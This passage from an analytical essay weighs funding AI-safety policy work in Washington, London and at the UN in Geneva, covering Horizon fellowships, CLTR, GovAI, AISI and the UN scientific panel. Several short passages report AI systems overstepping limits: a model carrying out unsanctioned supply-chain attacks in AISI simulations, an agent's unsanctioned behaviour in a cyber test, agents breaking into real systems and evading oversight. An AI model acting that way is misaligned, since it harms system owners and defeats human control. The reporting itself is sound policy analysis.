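The Institute for Progress (IFP), which Watney co-founded, has a broader agenda that includes high-skilled immigration and how governments fund science. Coefficient credits IFP with an "incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact," meaning that some policies would not have changed without it. The announcement of Watney's appointment gives no examples, and Coefficient is not a neutral judge because it funded IFP early on and then hired Watney. The praise is better evidence of what Coefficient wants more of than of IFP's impact, especially as Watney said he hoped to apply IFP's lessons across the wider policy world.

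The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains fellows with technical expertise and helps them find placements of one or two years, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* (2023) describes. The case for this is that politicians lean heavily on staff they trust, and that carrying out a policy is often harder than thinking of it. Training fellows in advance also matters. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. If an AI disaster led to a law that quickly, there would be no time to train the people drafting it.

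Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated evaluation, counts more than 50 fellows in policy roles, including at the State and Commerce departments and in both houses of Congress. Every fellow had found a placement, and all who had finished the program had stayed in policy or public service. These are good results, but the evaluators had no comparison group. People who apply for a policy fellowship already want to work in policy, and some would have stayed without the fellowship. The evaluators thought it was too early to be confident about the effect on careers.

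tlevin, a Coefficient grantmaker who writes on the EA Forum in a personal capacity, thinks the best measures of such a program are where people end up soon afterward and how good they are. On how good they are, tlevin could offer only a personal judgment that Horizon's fellows are good on average, and conceded that this was not a very satisfying answer. Neither measure would reveal whether a fellow had improved a law.

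Open Philanthropy has also funded AI policy work at defense research institutes. For example, Good Ventures' grant page *Center for a New American Security* lists a three-year grant for such work.

### When power changes hands

US chip policy has changed direction more than once. In his first term, Donald Trump mostly blacklisted individual Chinese companies such as Huawei. Biden expanded this into restrictions on whole categories of advanced chips and persuaded allies to join. In 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, Trump rolled back the broad controls and turned to promoting AI at home. The rollback came within three years of the controls that Muehlhauser had taken as his model.

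When power changes hands in Washington, staff change as well as policies. Political appointees usually leave when the president does, and jobs in Congress are nearly always partisan. Even a past donation can tie a trained specialist to one party and limit where they can work after an election. The next change comes in January 2027, when Democrats take over the majority. Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that one industry coalition already hopes for more attention to consumer protection.

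Coefficient works with both parties. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by its leaders Berger and Oehlsen, lists bipartisanship as a principle, and Watney's team wants support for AI governance that "survives changes in power." A funder who wants binding international agreements has little choice but to seek support from both parties, because treaties need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Watney's experience at both the center-left Progressive Policy Institute and the free-market R Street Institute helps. But most people in AI governance lean left, and Good Ventures has not considered itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI advocacy, so Open Philanthropy had to look for other donors for that work.

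A law is harder to undo than an executive order, so its mistakes can last longer. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that mostly dealt with prescriptions, while illegally made fentanyl was driving the rise in deaths. An AI law written for this year's models could go wrong in the same way.

The risk that a change of party will undo policy work in Washington is not a reason to prefer Geneva for agreements that need American consent, because the same elections could undo those too. The risk favors work elsewhere only where that work can succeed without Washington, for example by getting other governments to test models themselves.

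### Who pays the staff

The Horizon fellowships became controversial in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The dispute was about whether nonprofits should pay such salaries, since a 1970 law already allows them to.

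Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, argued that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, was more worried about the policies themselves. She thought that a focus on existential risk would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench a few companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on its board, but he held no shares and took no pay.

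Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program had no policy goals, didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk, and didn't send fellows to particular offices. However, Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document stating that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. According to the same document, the program valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, argued that rules for frontier models would fall hardest on the richest companies, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

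The charge of financial self-interest looks weak, given Moskovitz's promise. Stretton's point is harder to answer, because a funder can care about a law without making money from it. In April 2023, Muehlhauser publicly favored licensing frontier developers. By October, Senator Richard Blumenthal had a licensing plan, and a Horizon fellow was working in his office. Blumenthal's spokesperson said the senator made his own decisions but wouldn't say whether the fellow was working on the plan. There is no evidence that the fellow did anything improper, but outsiders had no way to check. A rule like Stretton's would have kept the question from coming up.

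Conservative media later took up the subject. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeats Stretton's criticism of Horizon, and *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) extends the suspicion to other organizations that warn about AI. Such coverage hurts a strategy that needs Republican votes.

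Congress could hire its own experts instead. It had an in-house technology office until 1995, when Newt Gingrich's Republican majority closed it. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) wants it rebuilt. Zwetsloot has said that government offices should ideally have permanent experts, and that he hopes fellowships like Horizon's will one day be unnecessary. But the government hires slowly and pays scientists much less than companies do, so ending the fellowships now would probably leave many offices with less expertise.

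### National advantage

American lawmakers may find it easier to support AI safety if it also helps the United States stay ahead of China. This is a problem for a funder whose final goal is an agreement that includes China. Suppose a senator votes for tighter security at AI companies to keep their models out of Chinese hands. Support for domestic rules has grown, but the senator may be less willing to let Chinese inspectors into an American data center, which would lower *u*. If Chinese officials decided that American safety policy was really meant to hold China back, they might demand more in return for a deal, and *m* would rise.

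Coefficient's own thinking shows signs of this tension. Berger and Oehlsen consider it very important for democracies to keep their lead in AI over authoritarian countries. The policy proposals they single out include the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, whose title is unlikely to reassure Beijing. In 2023 Muehlhauser was more doubtful about boosting American AI. He had come to suspect that subsidies for chipmaking and AI research did more harm than good, because they might bring transformative AI sooner. He thought high-skilled immigration, one of IFP's main subjects, might be an exception, since it moves existing talent rather than creating more.

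Supporters of the Washington approach reply that a secure lead might give American developers time to be careful, although competition among American companies could use up that time. Muehlhauser argued that controls on chipmaking equipment help keep the world on a single supply chain, where governments could later add safety mechanisms. Coefficient's work also goes beyond American advantage. Berger and Oehlsen value research on international institutions too, and Coefficient advertised for its China specialist in the same notice as its Washington grantmakers.

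The supply-chain reply works only if the safety mechanisms are acceptable to both sides. A chip that the US government can locate or switch off would help enforce American law, but China would be unlikely to trust it to verify a treaty. Engineers would need to design a version that China could inspect and that neither government could secretly control. A funder could pay a Washington group to work on either version, and the grant database might list both as "compute governance."

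## The case for funding British policy groups

A funder can back groups in London without believing Britain matters as much as the United States. The argument for Britain is that a smaller government is easier to reach and quicker to act, and that larger powers may later copy what it builds or accept its invitation to talk. A prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass a law, and can often set up a new public body without legislation. In the United States, 34 senators can block a treaty, a power no minority of British legislators has.

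Funding London does add a step that funding Washington doesn't have. Let *b* be the chance that a grant changes British policy, and *w* the chance that a grant of the same size produces the same change in American policy. Let *c* be the chance that the United States follows once Britain has acted. If only the American change matters, the London grant is the better one when

*b* × *c* > *w*.

If *c* is one in five (an invented number), the grant has to be more than five times as likely to succeed in London as in Washington. A funder who also values the British policy for its own sake, or expects other countries to copy it, can accept a smaller advantage. Most of the evidence on *b* and *c* comes from the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that Britain launched at the same time.

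### Bletchley and the AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023 and held it less than five months later. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first major intergovernmental meeting on frontier AI. The European Union and 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognized that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration was not binding, but both the United States and China signed it. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a recurring scientific review that GovAI researchers have helped write.

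Britain couldn't keep the later summits focused on catastrophic risk. By the Paris summit in February 2025, the hosts had widened the agenda well beyond it, and Britain and the United States both refused to sign the final declaration. Bletchley is good evidence that a middle power can get the larger powers to one meeting, but much weaker evidence that it can steer what they do next.

Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, wants to try again when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Among other things, people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in, developers should report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. AISI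 is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham conceded that the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027 (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026). So far the compact is only a British aim, and no other G20 government has to accept it.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has lasted better than the summits. It tests frontier models, often before release, for abilities such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. According to Eastern Eye, when Sunak announced it, critics feared that it would slow innovation or duplicate AI companies' own work.

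The charge that British work is duplicative now looks wrong. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. In July 2026, AISI warned that tests that limit a model's computing power can understate its hacking ability. *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (MLex, 2026) calls AISI a leading authority on this kind of testing.

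In September the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks target software that other programs rely on. A company has less reason than an outside evaluator to publish such a finding about its own product. But AISI also published an incident report on unsanctioned behavior by an AI agent during one of its own cyber tests, and by October it had changed the security of its evaluations.

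Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in 10 other countries, including France and Japan, and write that Britain often helped to set them up. This is the best evidence that *c* can be high. But the most important country, the United States, isn't a clear case of copying, because it announced its own institute in the same week as the Bletchley summit. Inspect, AISI's free software for testing models, is a better example, because several other national institutes use it, including the American one.

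In each of these cases, a government copied a testing body or its tools. Nobody knows whether governments would copy a British law on frontier AI as readily, because Britain has no law requiring developers to submit their models for testing.

British taxpayers fund AISI, so its successes support giving money to London think tanks like CLTR and GovAI only as far as those groups helped to create it, staff it or shape its work. The clearest link is Jade Leung, who helped to found and lead GovAI, according to GovAI's *Team*, and went on to become AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her latest promotion in September. Leung had also worked at OpenAI, so AISI might have wanted to hire her even without her time at GovAI.

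### What CLTR can show

Besides AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience works on biosecurity and on how the British government manages extreme risks in general. It looks for weaknesses in officials' plans and arranges for outside experts to work in government temporarily. Its stated influences include private-sector risk management and some ideas from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. Its chief executive, Angus Mercer, was previously a policy adviser and speechwriter at the Department for International Development. His background should help the centre get access to government, which is much of what a funder is paying for.

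The government has made some of the changes that CLTR's circle asked for. In 2021 Mercer and ten co-authors, including Leung and GovAI's Markus Anderljung, published a report on extreme risks. It recommended, among other things, that companies screen all synthetic DNA orders for dangerous pathogens and that the government appoint a chief risk officer. The government created a head of resilience in 2022 and published voluntary guidance on DNA screening in 2024.

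The order of events is consistent with the report having had an effect, but also with other explanations. American officials had already issued guidance on DNA screening in 2010, and Covid-19 gave every government a reason to rethink how it prepared for rare disasters.

Supporters also credit CLTR with influencing the UK Biological Security Strategy of 2023. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) reports on the third year of carrying it out, and researchers at King's College London judged that the government had mostly delivered what it set out to do, despite a change of administration and a tight economy. A Conservative government's strategy survived under Labour, unlike Biden's broad chip controls under Trump, which counts in Britain's favor for funders who worry about reversals. But outside evidence of CLTR's influence is missing. The King's researchers assessed how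 the government carried out the strategy and don't establish which parts of it came from CLTR.

CLTR's AI work raises the same difficulty. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarizes a September 2025 CLTR report on Britain's readiness for AI-related security incidents, such as disruption to critical infrastructure. About a year later, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on responding to serious incidents involving AI agents and on reporting near misses. The government also said it would consider using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services from AI systems that evade human oversight.

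CLTR deserves some credit for pressing for better preparation before the government acted. By October 2026, though, AI agents had broken into real computer systems, so ministers had little need for a think tank to tell them that incidents were possible. CLTR may have had more effect on the details, such as which incidents a company would have to report and to whom. A funder could check by asking the officials who drafted the plans which proposals they took from CLTR and which they already had.

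Founders Pledge reviewed CLTR's record in 2023 and recommended it to donors that August. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* describes the review as an independent evaluation of CLTR's effectiveness and strategy. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, a database that includes CLTR, describes its entries as groups that the charity vetted and funded "for their potential to create outsized impact."

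Potential is a sensible test for someone deciding where to donate next, but it is easier to show than that a particular British policy would have been different without CLTR. Founders Pledge also made its recommendation three months before Bletchley and two years before CLTR's report on AI emergencies, so its evaluation predates most of what a funder would now want to know about CLTR's AI work.

The people who could vouch for these groups are often close to them. Hamish Hobbs, CLTR's director of AI policy, is a GovAI affiliate. So is Michael Aird, who runs the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, which funds GovAI. Such ties are normal in a small field and may make the groups more effective, but they also make praise from a colleague or funder weaker evidence than the same praise from a civil servant with no connection to either group.

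### What GovAI can show

GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, nearly twice as much as in 2024. About 60% went on staff costs, including its fellows, and another 20% on premises and equipment, partly to fit out a central London office after moving from Oxford. Full-time staff, counting visitors, rose from around 30 to 40. AISI's budget is still roughly seven times as large. The 2025 grants from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures described earlier equal about half of GovAI's spending that year, so GovAI would probably have to shrink if its main funder left.

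In 2025 GovAI trained 81 seasonal fellows, up from about 36 the year before. Each spent three months on a supervised research project. The figure of 81 comes from GovAI's annual report, although executive director Ben Garfinkel's introduction to the report gives it as 74. Another 15 people held one-year posts as research scholars, and GovAI lent staff to the British technology ministry and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that does policy research. Former fellows and scholars have gone to AISI, CLTR, Google DeepMind and the US Senate.

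GovAI reports that about 60% of its alumni are in a longer-term AI governance role a year after their fellowship. At that rate, about 49 of the 81 fellows from 2025 would be in such roles. But the figure must come from earlier, smaller groups, because GovAI published it less than a year after the 2025 fellowships. GovAI also doesn't say what these people would have done without the program. It received 18,000 applications in 2025, more than 200 for each place, and people who get through such a tough selection might well have found jobs in the field anyway.

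Washington's Horizon fellowship has the same problem, but GovAI is well placed to fix its own. It could track the finalists it narrowly turned down and count how many work in AI governance a year later. If 50% did, GovAI's fellowship would be raising that share by about ten percentage points. If only 15% did, the case for funding more places would be very strong. GovAI recently built its first full database of alumni careers, so it already has the alumni data for this comparison.

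GovAI's best-documented role in rulemaking was in Brussels, where Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code explains how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. His appointment is public record, so funders can verify it. How much he changed the text is harder to say, because several people chaired the drafting and many others commented on it. Even so, this is a strong example for supporters of the London groups, because a London researcher helped write guidance for a law that applies to American developers, even though Britain has left the EU.

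GovAI has good access to British AI policymakers. In November 2025 it held an event on the two years since Bletchley, with talks from Leung and from Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Henry de Zoete, a former adviser to the prime minister, sat on the panel. De Zoete is now a director of AISI, and a year after the event he and Burnikell wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee, including its warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them.

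The letter shows how quickly technical advice can reach the top of the British government, but it is much weaker evidence for GovAI. De Zoete's appearance at an event shows that GovAI can get such people to attend, but not what they learned there. GovAI's own policy proposals have had less visible success. In 2025 its researchers proposed a flexible regulator for advanced AI, but AISI still relies on developers' cooperation.

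GovAI has also explored whether Britain could mediate between the United States and China. In September 2025 it held a roundtable on the subject with the British Foreign Policy Group, a think tank. Between 10 and 15 experts attended, under a rule that lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. The discussion was an early one meant to inform research, and GovAI doesn't claim that it changed anyone's policy. A mediator is most useful when two sides aren't talking, and the United States and China now have an official dialogue on AI safety.

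### GovAI's move toward Washington

A funder who gives to GovAI to influence Britain also pays for work in Washington. In October 2025 GovAI opened its first American fellowship there. It planned a larger one for the summer of 2026, a permanent office, and a part-time policy course for congressional staff, executive branch staff and think tank researchers. It also wants more of its research to be "relevant to and tailored for US policymakers."

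GovAI is probably spending a larger share of its new money in Washington than it did of its old money. It expected to host about 100 fellows in 2026, 19 more than in 2025, but planned to enlarge its British groups only slightly, so most of the extra places must be in Washington. GovAI may still spend most of its overall budget in London, but a funder deciding whether to give more should consider where the additional money would go.

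Some of the American work also has little to do with international rules on catastrophic risk. In 2025 GovAI's research for US policymakers covered export promotion, how the Department of Labor could measure AI's effects on jobs, and whether data centers are cheaper to build in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States (the costs were about the same). These are reasonable questions, and answering them may make policymakers more willing to listen to later advice on safety. A funder who wants the safety advice now could restrict the grant to that work rather than give general support.

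Even GovAI's classification as British is debatable. Most of its activity has been in London, but GovAI UK is a subsidiary of an American parent charity. Counting GovAI as American would raise the US share of the seven-group sample from half to 71% and cut Britain's total from $11.99 million to about $5.8 million. Describing GovAI as London-based will also become less accurate each year because of its Washington office.

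GovAI has excellent British contacts but is putting most of its new fellowship places in Washington, which suggests that it doesn't see British policy as the biggest gap. Its leaders haven't necessarily given up on Britain. London may be a good place to train people who then work in either capital, since AISI recruits there and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in the city. But for funders who specifically want to support British policy work, CLTR is a closer match.

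### Testing other countries' models

Apart from Google DeepMind, few frontier developers are based in Britain. British law can't stop a training run in California. AISI can't demand to see a model, because its access depends on voluntary agreements with companies.

The weakness became obvious in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official said the administration wanted to secure US systems first. Anthropic had already held back its Mythos 5.1 model. The administration dropped the request in October (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*), and the British government soon confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models.

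Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the loss of access at 17 days. That is the time between the first press reports of the request and of the reversal, so AISI may have gone without some models for longer. Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic hadn't submitted a model. Because the tests are meant to happen before release, a delay of a few weeks matters a great deal.

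Defenders of the British approach reply that expertise and tested methods can be shared across borders even when models can't. The White House could ask companies to withhold a model, but it couldn't take back Inspect, which anyone can download. People trained in London can work in Brussels or Washington, as Anderljung and many GovAI fellows have done. Other institutes can use findings such as AISI's warning about low-budget tests, whether or not they trust the British government.

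The reply is right about tools and people, but it would hold only for a while if AISI lost early access to new models. Testers learn what to look for by working with the newest models. After a year without early access, Inspect would still run, but AISI's ideas about which dangers to test for would fall behind those of the companies and the US government. British influence of this sort therefore depends partly on decisions in Washington, so funders can't fully escape American politics by choosing London.

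Parliament could reduce the dependence by making access for AISI a condition of selling frontier models in Britain. Narayan has said that the government will legislate "wherever necessary," but a British access law would be risky. The EU uses its market in a similar way, but the British market is much smaller, so a developer might release its models late in Britain or not at all. The White House has also already shown that it sees early access as something for Washington to grant. CLTR or GovAI could usefully work out a version that developers would accept, and a London group has an obvious advantage over an American one in doing so.

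AISI could also do more work that doesn't need unreleased American models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who write in a personal capacity, want it to help set standards for private testing firms and to consider a large research program on verification, the methods for checking claims about how an AI system was built and tested. The government also plans to support verification research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither of the AI superpowers. For example, British engineers might test a chip-monitoring device that neither Washington nor Beijing would accept from the other. But Chinese officials would have reason to question AISI's independence, since an American request was enough to cut off its supply of models.

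## The case for funding work in Geneva and at the UN

All 193 member states have a seat at the United Nations by right, while other governments attend a British summit only if British officials invite them. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance has argued since 2021 that this makes work at the UN worth funding. Open Philanthropy, SFF and Astralis have all supported the institute.

One argument for funding work in Geneva and at the UN is legitimacy. *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, the Simon Institute's 2023 submission to the UN, says that AI will affect everyone, so everyone needs a legitimate say in how it develops. In practice, a government is more likely to follow rules it helped write than rules made in Washington or Beijing. More than 100 countries are largely left out of the G7, the OECD and similar processes, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus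 on AI*.

The submission also warned that the UN system lacks technical expertise, nearly all of which is in companies and universities. A diplomat who first hears of model evaluations during a negotiation has to trust another delegation's experts, so training needs to come before the talks. Drafting also needs to start before then, because later texts tend to build on earlier ones. In a review of its first year, the Simon Institute said it hoped to help create "global reference frameworks" that campaigners could cite to their own governments.

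The institute's founders, Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer, also thought the work was neglected. When they announced the institute in 2021, the other policy groups in their field worked on the United States or Britain, and a little on the EU. With so few funders in Geneva, a small grant might matter more there than in a capital that has many. They expected the benefits to spread because almost every government has a mission in the city and what happens there "ripples back to national governments."

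### From catastrophic risks to frontier AI

Before the institute worked on AI, its projects included a tabletop exercise on pandemics for people working on the Biological Weapons Convention. Seifert and Stauffer planned to keep a low profile, train officials and connect them with researchers. They had no plans to make policy recommendations or run advocacy campaigns.

In its first year the institute ran 18 events, drew 504 attendees and built a database of 270 key contacts. One of its best results was a dinner that introduced biosecurity researchers to senior diplomats. The dinner cost $6,000 to $7,000 including staff time, and a biosecurity grantmaker said they would have paid about $50,000 for it. That is an impressive return, but the grantmaker was valuing access to diplomats, and nobody claimed that the dinner changed a policy. Founders Pledge looked at the institute in the same period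 and found it promising, but thought its record was too short to recommend it.

The institute narrowed its work to AI in 2023, according to Digital Watch. By then it had written the first UN report on existential risk and rapid technological change. Its new target was the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that UN members were about to negotiate. The 2023 submission made four proposals for it:

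- a program to build AI expertise, with scholarships for people from poorer countries
- a forum to coordinate independent audits of advanced AI, modeled on one at the International Atomic Energy Agency
- international sharing of reports on AI incidents
- safety standards that work across different national systems

When the first draft of the compact came out in 2024, the institute wrote a seven-page response. *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*, a post whose writer had spent a couple of hours trying to understand the UN's role in AI, summarized the response and warmly recommended it. In 2025 the institute advised on the design of the scientific panel and global dialogue that the compact had promised. It ran workshops to support the negotiations, a briefing series for missions in Geneva, and courses in English and French for missions in New York.

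So the institute now makes the kind of recommendations its founders once avoided. This makes its influence easier to check, since readers can compare a published recommendation with the final text. It may also make the institute look less neutral. A public invitation to an event with the Simon Institute in San Francisco opens with the West's need to keep "authoritarian AI capabilities in check." It then presents the institute's independent position and contacts with governments as a way to make up for America's shortage of diplomats. A Chinese diplomat who read it might question the institute's independence. The invitation also shows that the institute wants to help Washington as well as the UN.

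### What the UN has set up

UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. The compact committed them to creating the panel and the dialogue. They settled the details in August 2025 in General Assembly resolution 79/325, published as *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025).

The resolution gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They assess existing research and publish one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive." They can also publish shorter briefs on particular themes.

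The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. The UN states in its *FAQ* that the Dialogue "is not a negotiating forum." Both the Dialogue and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must stay out of military matters.

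The UN has some advantages over the series of summits that began at Bletchley. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) finds that those summits still depend on the host's preferred agenda and an improvised secretariat, which limits their long-term effect. The Dialogue has a mandate from the General Assembly and a secretariat drawn from existing UN bodies, although the resolution gives the secretariat no new money.

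Two of the institute's four proposals from 2023 are recognizable in the resolution, which lists AI capacity-building and compatible approaches to governance among the Dialogue's topics. The institute can't take much credit for capacity-building, because the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, was demanding it anyway. The resolution leaves out the other two proposals, shared audits and incident reports, which bear most directly on frontier AI.

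### How states voted

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, on AI, without a vote, according to the Assembly's record. At the same meeting, according to a UN press release, the United States demanded a recorded vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it. The United States could have done the same with the AI resolution but did not.

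Six months later, the United States changed its position. When the Assembly had to appoint the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote. The Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favor, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states didn't register a vote. The Republic reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor. In the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the American representative calls the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence." Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it thought had a conflict of interest.

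The vote is good evidence that the panel has broad support, but it is bad news for a funder whose main aim is to bind American developers. The United States, which voted no, has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the panel's preliminary report. China has about 15%. Its representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue," which is a request for help with AI more than for limits on it.

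Supporters of the UN route reply that the other states have some power. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) calls this "demand-side governance." Countries that control large markets, public purchasing, energy or infrastructure can influence how companies deploy AI, even if they develop no frontier models. Their consent would also matter if American rules became strict enough to push data centers abroad. But a purchasing rule in Brazil or Kenya affects a model after a company has built it, so this kind of power does little about dangers that come from training the model or using it inside the company.

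### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Organizations and individuals sent 1,532 written submissions beforehand.

The ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group whose submissions put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. Submissions were voluntary, so this isn't a survey of world opinion, but governments will decide what the UN does next. Their ranking also makes sense given who has the technology. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that the United States and China have most of the advanced chips and AI capabilities. A minister whose country has neither may well worry more about getting access to AI than about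 losing control of it.

Acting on the legitimacy argument therefore costs more than it first appears. If every state helps to write the rules, many will want chips, training or money in return for agreeing to safety measures. The institute recognised this early, and its 2023 submission included scholarships for poorer countries as well as audits and incident reports. If a funder pays only for the safety measures, diplomats will have little to offer in negotiations.

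The United States took part, but only at a working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues. The US government has called the meeting an overreach, so sending an adviser was better than staying away, but it doesn't suggest that Washington had changed its view.

The scientific panel, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, presented its preliminary report only four months after its first meeting. The panel found that AI agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind. It made no policy recommendations, which the co-chairs said would politicize its evidence. The panel also had little choice, because the resolution called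 for a "non-prescriptive" report.

The Dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, identified four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the divide between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The panel's warning about control wasn't among them, although safe and secure AI was one of the meeting's main themes. According to the UN, Secretary-General António Guterres announced a pledge on child safety and a network for capacity-building, and pressed for a global fund for AI.

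Experts were moderately positive about the meeting in a dialogue later in July, which Tanner and colleagues summarize. Several thought the panel's report had moved the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building to safety and security, but others found the debate abstract.

The experts also noted that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, while the UN calls it a recurring annual event. The resolution partly supports both descriptions, since it provides for annual meetings but names places only for 2026 and 2027. The future of both bodies depends on a review of the compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. More than 500 of the written submissions asked for the process to continue, but the member states will decide.

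### Consensus and ambition

Researchers at Chatham House, a London think tank, warn that the UN's search for consensus can reduce an agreement to the little that every state will accept. Critics had already said this about the Global Digital Compact. The researchers also doubt that the United States and China want a binding deal. The United States can regulate its own companies if it chooses to, and China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

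The drafts of resolution 79/325 give the objection some support. Under the first draft, reproduced in comments by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), the panel would assess AI's "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" and produce "timely and adaptive outputs" to keep up with rapid advances. The final text drops "capabilities" and replaces the timely outputs with one annual report. At the pace the panel measured, agents' capacity for software tasks would grow three- to eightfold from one report to the next.

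The limit on military subjects also became stricter. A later draft, the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), opened by describing the compact as covering the non-military domain. The final resolution applies the limit to everything the panel and the Dialogue do. This supports the institute's view that early wording lasts, although in this case the lasting wording narrowed the UN's work. Before the July meeting, Komaitis (2026) complained in *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva* that the meeting's geopolitical setting was getting far less attention than familiar questions of safety and innovation. Diplomats can't fully discuss rivalry over AI if they have to leave out its military uses.

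Despite the weaker wording, the panel still did much of the work proposed in the first draft. It reported on capabilities in a section on the science of AI and where it is heading. It can also publish briefs between its annual reports, although the first three it planned were on the environment, child safety and how well governance measures work. The lowest-common-denominator objection is therefore right about the text but less convincing about the work of the panel's 40 independent scientists.

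The institute's defenders can also use part of Chatham House's analysis. Chatham House accepts that such talks signal a willingness to cooperate and make further cooperation easier. It writes that international agreements "cannot proceed without shared basic assessments of risk." The panel's job is to produce those assessments. Chatham House also writes that the diplomats who would have to negotiate on AI are largely unaware of what it implies. Informing them is the institute's job. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, also thinks the panel could give governments a common basis of evidence, provided it balances independence, expertise and political legitimacy.

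Chatham House expects that lasting rules may come only after a crisis. Officials already trained to understand frontier AI would be very useful in the first weeks of that crisis, as the Horizon fellows might be in Washington. But diplomats usually change posts every few years. Someone who took a course in Geneva in 2025 may be working on fisheries in another capital when the crisis comes, so a funder would have to pay for the training repeatedly. The evidence may have a longer effect than the training, but only if governments use it, and in July the co-chairs found no agreement on its most alarming finding.

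### How neglected the work is

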